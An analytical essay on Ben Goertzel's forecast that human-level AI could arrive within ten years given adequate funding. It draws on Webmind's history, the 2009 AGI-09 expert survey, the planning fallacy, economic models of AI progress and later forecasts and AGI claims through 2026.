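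They also need far more computing power than Goertzel had in mind. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. The cluster of 36 PCs imagined above would need almost nine million years to perform that many, and a million such PCs running nonstop would need more than 300 years.

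The hardware premise was therefore wrong by a wide margin for the approach that has gone furthest. It may have been right for Goertzel's approach, which might have needed much less computation, but nobody has built a comparably general system with so little. Yudkowsky shared the premise, saying in 2008 that he didn't think hardware was holding back general AI at all, and that just making proper use of a billion operations a second would be a tremendous challenge.

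The design premise has fared little better. Some critics in 2001 wanted Webmind to be more like a neural network, and Goertzel answered that a careful analysis had found nothing such a system could do that his could not. That may be true in principle, since very different programs can compute the same things. But developers found that they could keep improving neural networks with more data and computing power, whereas Goertzel's team was struggling to tune a program with many specialised parts. In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky mocked people who built a massively parallel neural network in imitation of the brain and were shocked when nothing much happened. He was right that resembling a brain is not enough, but he too underestimated what such networks could do once people could train them on a large scale.

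The networks also depended on ideas that nobody had in 2001. The transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, dates from 2017. A generously funded team that set out in 2001 to build today's systems would have needed more than routine work. It would have had to discover the transformer, or something equally good, and would also have needed computers that did not exist.

Goertzel was more accurate about data. Some critics argued that the internet alone was too poor an environment for a program to become intelligent. He conceded that a program might eventually need eyes and ears, but thought the objection was mostly anthropomorphism, because there was so much data online. Large language models have since learned a great deal from text, much of it from the internet.

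## Did specialists think more money would bring it sooner?

Most of the specialists Ben Goertzel surveyed did not expect more money to make much difference. In March 2009, he, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington DC. They asked when AI would reach four milestones, and how those dates would change if AGI research received a vast sum of money. The estimates changed by only a few years.

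### Who answered, and how

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an article for h+ Magazine, reports that eleven of the group worked in academia, including six PhD students. Three led research at independent AI organisations, three did so at information-technology organisations, and two were researchers at major corporations. The other two were an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

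The milestones were:

- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine years old
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

Baum (2010) says in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that the questionnaire was adapted from earlier studies of expert judgement, in particular one on how airborne particles affect the climate. For each milestone, respondents gave a best estimate for the year and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). This is more informative than a single year because two people whose best estimate is 2040 may differ greatly in how sure they are.

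For the Turing test, the median answers were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Elhefnawy (2010), in a blog post about the article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, notes that 15 of the 21 expected a computer to pass by the 2040s, but that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. According to destinyland's Slashdot post, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, seven people expected AI to produce Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and five of them expected superhuman intelligence alongside it.

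The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the first three. Some thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science because the machine would also have to fake human weaknesses. In a later blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), one respondent found it odd that more people expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 10 to 20 years than expected one to match a third-grader in that time. The figures were 42% and 38%, a difference of one person among the 21 respondents.

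The test was also ambiguous. When participants asked which version the researchers meant, they were encouraged to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test. AI Impacts infers that the researchers had ordinary social conversation in mind, not a test of everything a person can do. The 2040 date may therefore refer to something easier than human-level AI.

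### What $100 billion would change

Sources differ on the size of the hypothetical budget. Goertzel and colleagues give it as $100 billion a year, while AI Impacts gives $100 billion and reports that a typing error turned it into $1 billion on some forms. People who received those forms were considering a sum at least a hundred times smaller, so the survey can't show precisely what effect the larger sum would have. But even $1 billion was 40 times the $25 million that Goertzel asked for in 2010.

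A shift of a few years implies that specialists expected more money to speed up the work only slightly. In 2009, their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 31 years away. If funding brought that date forward by three to five years, the work would take 26 to 28 years, so the average pace would rise by 11% to 19%.

Goertzel had expected extra funding to make a much bigger difference than the respondents did. In 2007 he gave a date of 2020 for human-level AI with a concerted funding effort, and around 2040 if it came from copying the brain. The respondents' median date without extra funding was also 2040. They largely agreed with him about how long AI would take without a special effort, but he thought such an effort could save about 20 years.

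The AGI-09 dates are probably too early, because a conference on AGI attracts people who think AGI is feasible. At AI@50, a 2006 conference of mostly mainstream researchers, 41% of those polled thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought computers would never do it. Muehlhauser thought most such surveys had asked the wrong people or chosen them haphazardly. The survey he trusted most went to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, and the median date given for a 50% chance was 2050. That date was for a machine able to do most human jobs, so optimism may not explain all of the ten-year difference from AGI-09.

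It is harder to say whether the choice of respondents also biased the answers about money. Goertzel and colleagues argued that the doubts were very likely sincere, since the respondents would gain most from extra funding. That is a good reason to think they weren't seeking grants, but a government that spent $100 billion might well have given it to somebody else's project. Several respondents instead recommended modest sums for a variety of groups, which would have suited small teams like their own.

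Goertzel also had a stake in the answer, because he was seeking $25 million for a small team. The finding about massive funding was awkward for his claim that AI was ten years away "if we really, really try", but it didn't weaken his request.

### Why money might do little

Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable and dedicated people. If so, more money would help little once those people were all working on the problem full-time.

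There may also have been very few suitable researchers to fund. Voss roughly estimated in 2001 that only 80 researchers were working on general intelligence from sound premises. $100 billion divided among them would come to $1.25 billion each, so a funder would have to spend nearly all of it on newcomers, whom the 80 would first have to train.

Several respondents thought massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn their attention to "making money and administration". Another expected it to increase corruption and the "oppression of dissenting views" in the long run. This could happen if the people who ran the largest project also decided which ideas were promising.

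One respondent compared the development of AGI to evolution. Researchers build each generation of tools with the previous one, and the tools need time to mature even in a crash programme.

A funder would also have had trouble choosing what to fund. The survey asked about seven technical approaches, among them neural networks, probability theory and large hand-coded collections of knowledge. Probability theory had the most support, but no technique had strong support from more than a few people. The respondents agreed only that combining many approaches was better than relying on one. Several pointed out that well-funded projects built on a single paradigm had failed before, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. Goertzel had blamed that failure on the lack of a theory of mind, and both explanations imply that a large budget can't make up for the wrong plan.

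### One Manhattan Project or many teams

In 2007, Goertzel drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Physicists had already discovered nuclear fission when that project began, and much of its money went into industrial plants for making the bombs' uranium and plutonium, which is the kind of work that money can speed up. The project also developed several production methods at once because nobody knew which would succeed. An AI programme with the same budget would lack this protection against a wrong choice if it put everything into one design.

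Suppose there are ten approaches to human-level AI, each with a 10% chance of being right. A funder who backs only one has at most a 10% chance of success, however much they spend. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, a funder who backs all ten has a 65% chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.9^10).

The approaches may not be independent, because they could all lack the same idea. If there is a 50% chance that none of them can work, and each has a 20% chance otherwise, the chance that at least one is right falls to about 45%, which is still far higher than the 10% chance for any single approach.

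Goertzel still supported funding, but he read the survey as a warning about how to spend the money. He wanted to fund a dozen of the right people, or a hundred independent teams, rather than one large project like the Manhattan Project. If each team had the budget he proposed in 2010, a hundred teams would cost $2.5 billion.

The respondent with the blog arrived at a similar sum. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, they wrote that the right people could develop AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, but that a government would struggle to identify them. They proposed giving several teams $10 to $30 million each and then moving money towards those with the best results. Such a programme would cost $2 to $4 billion, at least four times as much as funding the right people from the start, and "almost certainly could succeed in ten years".

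This respondent also assumed that industry and governments would keep funding electronics, computer science and narrower kinds of AI. The $4 billion total excluded that spending, so the plan depended on much more money. The plan also required funders to recognise promising results early. Goertzel didn't expect his design to show general intelligence until its parts ran together, so his team might have lost its funding in the first round of cuts.

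Dividing the money can also leave every team with too little. If the right approach works only at a very large scale, as neural networks turned out to, a hundred small teams could try it and all conclude that it fails.

In the following decade, some projects grew much larger than others, without any central plan. A survey of AGI projects by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) found that the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, and DeepMind and OpenAI, which later became leading developers of large language models. A large project had therefore not necessarily chosen the most productive approach, although the language models did need large budgets.

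In 2020, Mind Matters reported Goertzel's view that Google and Microsoft, which backed DeepMind and OpenAI respectively, were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends". He still named lack of funding as one of the main obstacles to AGI, so he wanted money for approaches like his own. He had also come to see computers as an obstacle, because their design was not well suited to AGI.

### Which ten-year claim the survey weakens

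The survey counts most strongly against the claim that money is the main thing missing, and that enough of it would probably bring human-level AI within ten years. If the funding made all the dates for the Turing test four years earlier, a machine would have a 10% chance of passing by 2016 and a 50% chance by 2036. A straight line between those dates gives a chance of about 16% by 2019, ten years after the survey, compared with slightly under 10% without the money. The respondents thus allowed that a machine could pass within ten years, but they expected money to add little to the chance. These percentages are rough because they combine the median answers of people who disagreed with one another.

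Goertzel's own claim was narrower and concerned a $25 million project to build an AI toddler, which the survey did not ask about. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) describes the experts as sceptical of massive funding, "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches". Someone could hold that view and still think a small, well-chosen grant would achieve a great deal.

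Even so, the answers are some evidence against the narrower claim. A budget of $100 billion would pay for Goertzel's project 4,000 times over. Anyone who believed that he, or any other known team, needed only $25 million to get most of the way to human-level AI should have expected $100 billion to bring the date forward by decades. The exceptions are people who feared that the funder would overlook the right team or that so much money would ruin the field, as some respondents did. The other respondents probably did not believe that any existing team had a design that needed only money.

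### Computing power and researchers

Economists would approach the question by measuring how much research output rises when its inputs do. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) does this for AI with data covering five decades, including an index of the best results in machine learning. It uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, with computing power in the place of capital:

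output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A stands for everything else that affects productivity. The paper gives computing power an exponent of 0.2. The exponent for researchers is then 0.8 if the two add up to one, as they usually do in this function. With these exponents, doubling computing power raises output by 15%, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%.

The paper nevertheless presents its model as support for the idea that Moore's law has been the main driver of progress in AI. The formula allows for this because computing power has grown so much. Doubling every two years for 50 years multiplies computing power by about 33 million, which multiplies output by 32 under the formula. Getting the same increase from researchers alone would take 76 times as many of them.

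The exponent also gives a rough idea of how far a sudden increase in computing power might have moved the 2040 date. In the table, output means the pace of progress towards the Turing test, and the number of researchers stays constant.

| Increase in computing power in 2009 | Pace of progress | Years saved if the pace would otherwise be constant | Years saved if computing power doubles every two years anyway |
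|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.15 times | 4 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 11 | 6 |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 19 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 4 times | 23 | 16 |

The last column is lower because the money buys computing power that would have become cheap later anyway. At that rate of doubling, researchers would have had ten times as much within seven years without special funding.

The respondents expected the money to save a few years, which corresponds to an increase of between 2 and 10 times. AI researchers could probably have bought a much larger increase with $100 billion a year. If the formula holds for such a large increase, the respondents underestimated how much time the money could save, even if all of it went on computers.

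That is a big assumption. The exponent describes decades of fairly gradual growth, when researchers had time to find uses for each new generation of machines. The paper also calls for better estimates of how much computing power has gone into AI research, an input to its calculation. Its index records progress on tasks that researchers already knew how to measure. If human-level AI requires an idea that nobody has had, output could rise for years without bringing it closer.

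*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* identifies a limit to what spending can achieve. Funders can speed up AI by devoting a larger share of the world's computing power to it, but that share can't exceed 100%, so this can't make up for a slowdown in Moore's law forever. The paper concludes that the need for highly skilled researchers will grow as Moore's law slows. Several AGI-09 respondents had also thought that skilled people mattered more than large budgets.

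Many researchers still think that ideas are missing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mainly academics, for a 2025 report. According to the research firm AIMultiple, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. A funder who agreed could still put money into looking for new approaches, as the AGI-09 respondents who favoured many small groups had recommended.

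## Can a conditional timeline be tested if its condition was never met?

Nobody gave Goertzel the money he asked for, so the absence of human-level AI by 2016 did not prove him wrong. In elementary logic, "if the money comes, AI will arrive within ten years" is true whenever the money doesn't come, whatever happens to AI. Goertzel meant the stronger claim that ten years of serious effort would have been enough, and nobody can observe what would have happened if that effort had been made.

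Some evidence still exists. Goertzel made shorter forecasts when he had funding, and he later received more, while other people received far more. This evidence can't replace the experiment that was never run, but it can make the claim more or less believable.

Suppose a reader gives Goertzel an even chance of being a good judge of how much work his project needs. A good judge might have a 30% chance of twice wrongly believing that the program was nearly finished, and a poor judge a 90% chance. After learning that this happened, the reader should lower the chance that Goertzel is a good judge from 50% to 25% (0.15 ÷ 0.60). The percentages are invented, but Goertzel did make this mistake twice at Webmind.

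### Three funded years at Webmind

Webmind had money from early 1998 until the spring of 2001. The fullest account is the essay Goertzel wrote a week after the company closed. He was looking for new investors at the time, so his description of the technical progress is probably generous.

The funding was never secure. One co-founder's family provided enough money for the first few months. A column in the Wall Street Journal then attracted wealthy readers, who funded the company for another half-year or so. More than once, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the company had to pay its staff. The pressure eased in 1999, when a small Chicago venture-capital firm invested and a retired financier, Andy Siciliano, became chief executive and invested his own money. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. The AI team peaked at 50, so most of the staff were probably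 doing other work, such as building and selling software that predicted financial markets or sorted documents.

Goertzel does not give his original deadline for the thinking machine. But in his account of how the company might have succeeded, a program could hold a human-level conversation in early 1999, after a year of work.

By then the program could find useful correlations between the news and the markets, but the team had learned from experiments that running it across many computers was a bigger job than they had thought, and that a really smart system would need billions of software agents. During 1999 they divided the program into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. When the modules began to work together, Goertzel thought real intelligence was "just around the corner".

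The growing complexity of the agents overloaded the code, and the team spent the autumn of 1999 and early 2000 rewriting the core of the system from scratch. The program also learned little language by extracting patterns from texts, so they added databases of linguistic rules. They then concluded that it would have to learn from experience as a child does, which required new kinds of agents. By the end of 2000 they had written nearly all the code, and Goertzel again believed they were "almost there", with the engineering basically done and the teaching about to start.

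Version 0.5, which the team completed at the start of 2001, was the first to combine all the modules, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously. One engineer rewrote the most critical parts of its 750,000 lines of code in about 5,000 lines of a faster language, which renewed Goertzel's optimism. By then the company was running out of money. An overseas media firm had withdrawn from a deal after eight months of negotiation, and much of the replacement funding fell through when the news reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

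| When | What Goertzel expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | A thinking machine, perhaps after about a year | Still unfinished after three years |
| 1999 | Real intelligence "just around the corner" | A rewrite that lasted into 2000 |
| End of 2000 | Teaching about to begin | A program hundreds of times too slow to teach |
| April 2001 | A first version 18–24 months after new funding | The team lost its funding and continued in its spare time |

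Nobody can test the last forecast, because its condition was never met, but the other three are testable because the team was already working and being paid when he made them. After the team had done three years of paid work, he estimated that the first version was still 18 to 24 months away, which is longer than he seems to have allowed for the whole job.

His estimate of how much was finished also fell. In April 2001 he called the machine three-quarters complete. In the 2010 post *what would it take to move rapidly*, he said he had been refining his current design since about 1996 and that maybe 40% of it was implemented. The two figures concern different programs, and refining a design can add work to it. But since his estimate was lower nine years later, he did not know in 2001 how much work the job would take.

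### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in the late 1970s. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 1994) reports the classic experimental evidence, from 37 psychology students who predicted when they would submit their honours theses. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. About 30% finished by their predicted date. The students also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible, and their average answer, 48.6 days, was still about a week too short.

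Further experiments suggested why. When people thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about how they would do the task and seldom about how long earlier tasks had taken. The bias disappeared when the researchers made them recall those earlier tasks and relate them to the new one. People who predicted how long someone else would take tended to overestimate instead.

The students needed about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. If Goertzel originally allowed a year, and if the 18 to 24 months he asked for in 2001 had been enough, Webmind's first version would have taken about five times as long as planned. He said in 2008 that an error of that size would not change his mind about the project.

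The comparison has limits. The students knew that people finish theses, and could have asked how long last year's students had taken. Nobody had ever built a thinking machine, so Goertzel had no completed projects to compare with his own. That makes a large error in his forecast more likely, and means no experiment on theses can show how large. By April 2001 he did have one relevant case, Webmind itself, and he still forecast a first version within two years.

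Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

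This fits the experiments fairly well, because the company heads were predicting their own projects and most of the others were observers. But an error of a factor of one to three is much smaller than the one Goertzel appears to have made at Webmind. Insiders' forecasts can be quite useful when the work is well funded and the method is already producing results, but neither was true of Webmind.

### Goertzel's defence

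Goertzel answered the charge of slowness in the same 2001 essay. He argued that creative research is "inherently inefficient" because researchers have to experiment and can rarely be sure which work will matter. His team had gone partway down many dead ends and turned back, and he thought that if they eventually succeeded, it would be because they were willing to do this. He wrote that they could do it all much faster a second time, but only because of what they had learned.

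He wished he had raised enough money at the start to last five years. Companies that design new computer chips sometimes get such funding, and he thought he could probably have got it too in 1998 if he had known more about business.

Five years from early 1998 would have ended in early 2003. In April 2001 he estimated that the first version would come between October 2002 and April 2003, so five years would have been just about enough if there were no further setbacks. If the remaining work had overrun as much as the students' theses did, it would have lasted until late 2003 or mid-2004.

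Goertzel's comparison with chips also weakens his argument. As he describes them, chip companies can begin with a well-understood overall design and spend years working out the details, which they can schedule. Creative research with many dead ends is much harder to schedule, so nobody could have known in 1998 that five years would be enough. He attributed the past delays to research of this kind, but his forecast treated the remaining work as engineering.

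Goertzel could be right on both counts if the research was finished by 2001, as he believed. He wrote that the team stopped having new ideas during 2000 because it no longer needed them, and that later changes for speed left the basic concept intact. Nobody can check this, because the money ran out before the team had a program fast enough to teach. Webmind is therefore good evidence about Goertzel's schedules but much weaker evidence about his design.

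### What his later projects received

OpenCog had some paid work but began with far less funding than Goertzel wanted. A two-year project in Hong Kong brought together several of its developers, but his 2010 plan called for 33 people. OpenCog's published roadmap still listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. A more cautious developer in Hong Kong said nobody could realistically estimate how many years the work would take, but that with adequate funding it was unlikely to need more than about 20.

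SingularityNET, a platform founded in 2017 for running AI programs on many computers with no central owner, raised about $36 million that December by selling digital tokens. This was more than the $25 million that Goertzel had budgeted in 2010 for five years of work on an AI toddler. A critic could argue that this met his funding condition, though the money also had to pay for building and running the platform, so $25 million may not have gone to the one design. Goertzel evidently did not think the condition had been met, since in 2020 he was still saying that human-level AI depended on "reasonable funding" for another of his projects, TrueAGI.

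These projects produced the platform and Hyperon, a new version of the OpenCog design that Goertzel's team was still building in 2020. SingularityNET was also offering more than $1 million in grants to developers of beneficial AGI in late 2024, according to TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*. None of this work has produced human-level AI. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (January 2026), Goertzel listed Hyperon among several approaches that teams were still pursuing.

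### Three versions of the claim

"Ten years if we really try" can be read in three ways, each of which has had a different history. It could mean that Goertzel's own design would work with about $10 million a year, that at least one of many independent teams taking different approaches would succeed, or that an effort by society as a whole would lead to human-level AI.

Goertzel's design has never had ten years of full funding, so the first version of his forecast has not strictly been tested. But evidence from Webmind and the OpenCog roadmap makes its timetable hard to believe. If the design needs a decade or two longer, it might still work, but an investor who funded it for ten years would not have had human-level AI by then.

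Nobody has tried the second version of the condition, which called for funding a hundred teams. The SingularityNET grants totalled about 1/2,500 of what that would cost on Goertzel's 2010 budget. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but most of it goes into neural networks and the chips and data centres that run them. Several rival firms use broadly similar methods, so having more than one firm gives little protection if those methods share a flaw.

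The third version has come closest to a real test. In their 2026 interview, Shapira pointed out that the ten years were over and suggested that people had not tried hard enough. Goertzel agreed that "the species certainly didn't", and added that now it does. He said trillion-dollar companies were now focusing on AGI and governments were making policies for it, but those who controlled the resources had been unwilling to start until ChatGPT startled them. The United States had no Manhattan Project for AGI, he said, but huge companies were doing something close to one. Their current spending is many times the cost of the original project, which was about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money.

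In an undated set of answers on his website, however, Goertzel also required the money to be spent well. He thought human-level AI could take three to five years with a massive infusion of money "orchestrated very intelligently". If no massive and "well-done" infusion came, his best guess was between 2020 and 2035. He could therefore accept that the money has come but deny that anyone has spent it well, and his 2020 criticism of Google and Microsoft suggests he might.

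François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems, said in a 2024 podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn funding away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeats the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet made it before language-model systems improved greatly on his organisation's tests.

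Chollet may be right about where the money should have gone, but a supporter of the ten-year claim could then blame every failure on unwise spending. "Adequate funding" would mean whatever funding would have worked, and no outcome could disprove the claim. To avoid this, the forecaster has to say beforehand what would count as wise spending. Goertzel did so for his own project in 2010, when he listed the staff he would hire, but he gave no such list for society as a whole.

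The arrival of human-level AI would also be hard to interpret. If it came in 2030, that would not show that ten years of effort from 2006 would have produced it by 2016. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a project that began in 2022 could buy 256 times as much computing power for the same money as one that began in 2006. It could also use the transformer, which did not exist in 2006.

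Goertzel told Shapira that people put large sums into a technology only after someone has shown that it works. If so, the money came partly because success was already closer, and an early success would be weak evidence of what the same money would have done in 2006.

Shapira conceded that a real effort could have brought human-level AI forward by a few years, but asked how Kurzweil had known that humanity would try just hard enough to reach it by 2029. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's curves already included people's usual reluctance to invest in anything unproven, and that chips too would have improved much faster if people had really tried in 1995. On this account, Kurzweil forecast what would happen if investors behaved as they normally do, so events can show whether he was right. Goertzel's claim was about what would happen if investors were less reluctant than usual. They weren't in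 the 2000s, so the events of that decade can't test it.

### When the ten years began

Even people who agree about what counts as human-level AI can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different starting years.

| Start | Reason for choosing it | End of ten years | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | Webmind's first funding | Early 2008 | The money stopped in 2001 |
| 2006 | Goertzel's talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" | 2016 | No human-level AI, and no special effort |
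| About 2010 | Industry began to invest heavily in AI | About 2020 | No human-level AI |
| December 2017 | SingularityNET's token sale | December 2027 | Still running |
| November 2022 | The release of ChatGPT | November 2032 | Still running |

The third row relies on Russell's remark about industry's spending on AI by the mid-2010s. A critic who counts that spending as really trying can say the claim failed years ago. A supporter can answer that most of the money paid for narrow applications, such as recognising photographs and choosing advertisements, and that the effort Goertzel meant began only with ChatGPT.

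The supporter's answer is reasonable and agrees with what Goertzel told Shapira. But Goertzel chose that starting point in 2026, knowing that the earlier dates had passed and that AI was advancing quickly. Nobody in 2006 could have used it to decide when to check his forecast. The 2017 start is the least favourable of those whose forecast periods have not ended, and it would test only his own organisation, which may never have spent the required sum on the design.

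### Is human-level AI here already?

If AGI has already arrived, the forecasts in the last two rows of the table have succeeded. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the start of the "AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Both companies make money from AI. According to Mondaq's *Special Edition*, Brockman also admitted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" with no single threshold.

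The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, replied within days in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. One of them is ARC-AGI-3, in which a program explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the test's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. The first score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the difference between the two suggests how much the software around a model contributes.

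In the Mondaq piece, a chief executive who also studies AGI distinguishes the ability to reason and combine knowledge from the ability to act in the world and get results. He thinks AI has reached the first, though unevenly, but has a long way to go on the second because it is still far behind people in complex and unfamiliar settings. Much paid intellectual work takes place in such settings. Muehlhauser's definition covers nearly all occupations, so a score on one family of puzzles can't establish that a machine meets it.

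Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, another company that makes leading models, and does not think these models have reached AGI. *It's Soon* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. To pass his proposed "Einstein Test", an AI that knew only the physics available to Einstein would have to arrive at general relativity by itself. This is a higher standard than the range of work an ordinary person can do, since many people who do intellectual work for a living would fail the test.

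Results in mathematics have sharpened the dispute. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with several other results. Armstrong and Sotala had used proving that hypothesis as their example of an insight nobody can schedule. If the proof holds up, AI can now contribute to work of that kind. But according to the article, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the machines' output. These are arguably the hardest parts of a mathematician's job to replace.

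Croxton (2026) writes in *I was seriously wrong* that some experts think even superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. This forecast can't settle whether a human-level machine exists today. The public evidence shows systems that exceed most people at a growing number of intellectual tasks, but it does not yet show one that can do the whole range.

### Goertzel's dates since 2018

Goertzel has gone on forecasting, and his more recent dates mostly have no funding condition.

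| Date of forecast | What he said about human-level AI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Less than ten years away | By 2028 |
| 2020 | Five to twenty years | 2025–2040 |
| 2020 | Five to seven years, with reasonable funding for TrueAGI | 2025–2027 |
| Early 2024 | Most likely 2029 or 2030, perhaps 2027 | 2027–2030 |
| Late 2024 | Three to five years | 2027–2029 |
| January 2026 | "Possible, not probable" during 2026 | 2027 or later |
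| By April 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |
| Spring 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027–2032 |

The 2018 forecast comes from a conference on human-level AI in Prague, where Goertzel said that the core algorithms already existed and that researchers needed to connect them in different ways. Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* reports that 37% of the attendees polled expected human-level AI within ten years. Goertzel's company, SingularityNET, helped run the poll. On the last day, several speakers agreed to name a date, largely for fun. One said between 20 and 2,000 years. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and said he would delay the event until then so he could have a great party.

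Two articles report different timelines from the same talk at a 2024 summit in Panama. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* gives 2029 or 2030 as the likely date and 2027 as a possibility, while Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* gives a range of three to eight years. Both headlines feature 2027, the earliest date the speaker allowed, so readers who saw only the headlines would have thought he expected it by then.

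The estimate of two to three years in the April row comes from a Forbes interview that Mint's *AI-proof your future with these 3 skills* summarises. The interviewee was talking about a fully independent human-level AI, which he thought would make the vast majority of human jobs obsolete. This standard is demanding and close to the one Muehlhauser proposed.

Between 2018 and 2026, his expected date moved by only about a year, from no later than 2028 to 2029. This is a marked improvement on Webmind, where three years of work brought the finish no closer. But he is now forecasting the whole field, so the improvement doesn't show that he has become a better judge of his own projects.

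Goertzel's date is also no longer independent of Kurzweil's. He told Shapira that Kurzweil had been remarkably accurate, and recalled agreeing with the 2029 date at the time. That recollection is hard to reconcile with his 2007 talk, which gave one date well before 2029 and another well after it.

He still disagrees with the companies about method. He thinks language models can be a valuable part of a human-level AI but not its centre, because they can't keep learning after training without losing what they knew, and because they mostly recombine what people have fed them. He thinks the missing ideas already exist in older AI research and someone has to integrate them in the right way, much as he argued for Webmind in 2001. He now expects the work to be finished in about 2029, but says it could take until 2032, ten years after the release of ChatGPT.

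## How should conditional timelines be recorded and scored?

By 2018, people had made around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to an AI Impacts count cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Few people will read them all in the original, so they rely on lists and databases, where a compiler has usually reduced each one to a name and a year. This can drop the condition from a conditional timeline, and readers then treat it as an unconditional prediction that came true or failed.

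### Kevin Kelly's list

In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the writer Kevin Kelly listed the year in which he understood each of several people to expect the Singularity. He suspected that forecasters choose dates just before they expect to die, so that the technology arrives in time to save them. The idea is named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Kelly's earliest dates were 2001 for Nick Hogard, 2004 for Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky, and he gave no references for them.

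A reader who knew some of the people on Kelly's list complained that the years were misleading. Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole 21st century and beyond, and 2004 was only his earliest date for fast enough hardware. Yudkowsky's 2005 was the low end of a range that he had widened in both directions from his real guess until he thought the Singularity was unlikely to fall outside it.

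The same year appears in an early text by Yudkowsky, who wrote that he did not "project" a date for the Singularity but had a target of 2005. He thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him $100 million a year. If Kelly took the date from that text, he turned a goal with a funding condition into a prediction. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote up to 2001.

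Kelly was not consistent either. He listed 2070 as the forecast of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also given a range of 5 to 500 years. The low end would have put Minsky among the earliest forecasters on the list.

Other compilers have chosen different years for the same people. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned website about past predictions, lists Bostrom's prediction as 2033 and still open, and Yudkowsky's as 2010 and closed. The two lists differ by 29 years on Bostrom, and both years are earlier than his median date.

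### 257 predictions and 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found by searching the literature for the Singularity Institute. It included philosophical claims, such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, wrote that 95 of the 257 could be "construed" as timelines for human-level AI. He stressed the word because very few forecasters had named a year and a probability.

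Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, explains how he turned each of the 95 into a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source collected the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only some lesser or greater form of AI, he used that date without correcting it.

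He also had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. He published a copy of the data without his estimates and invited readers to produce their own, advising them to choose their criteria in advance.

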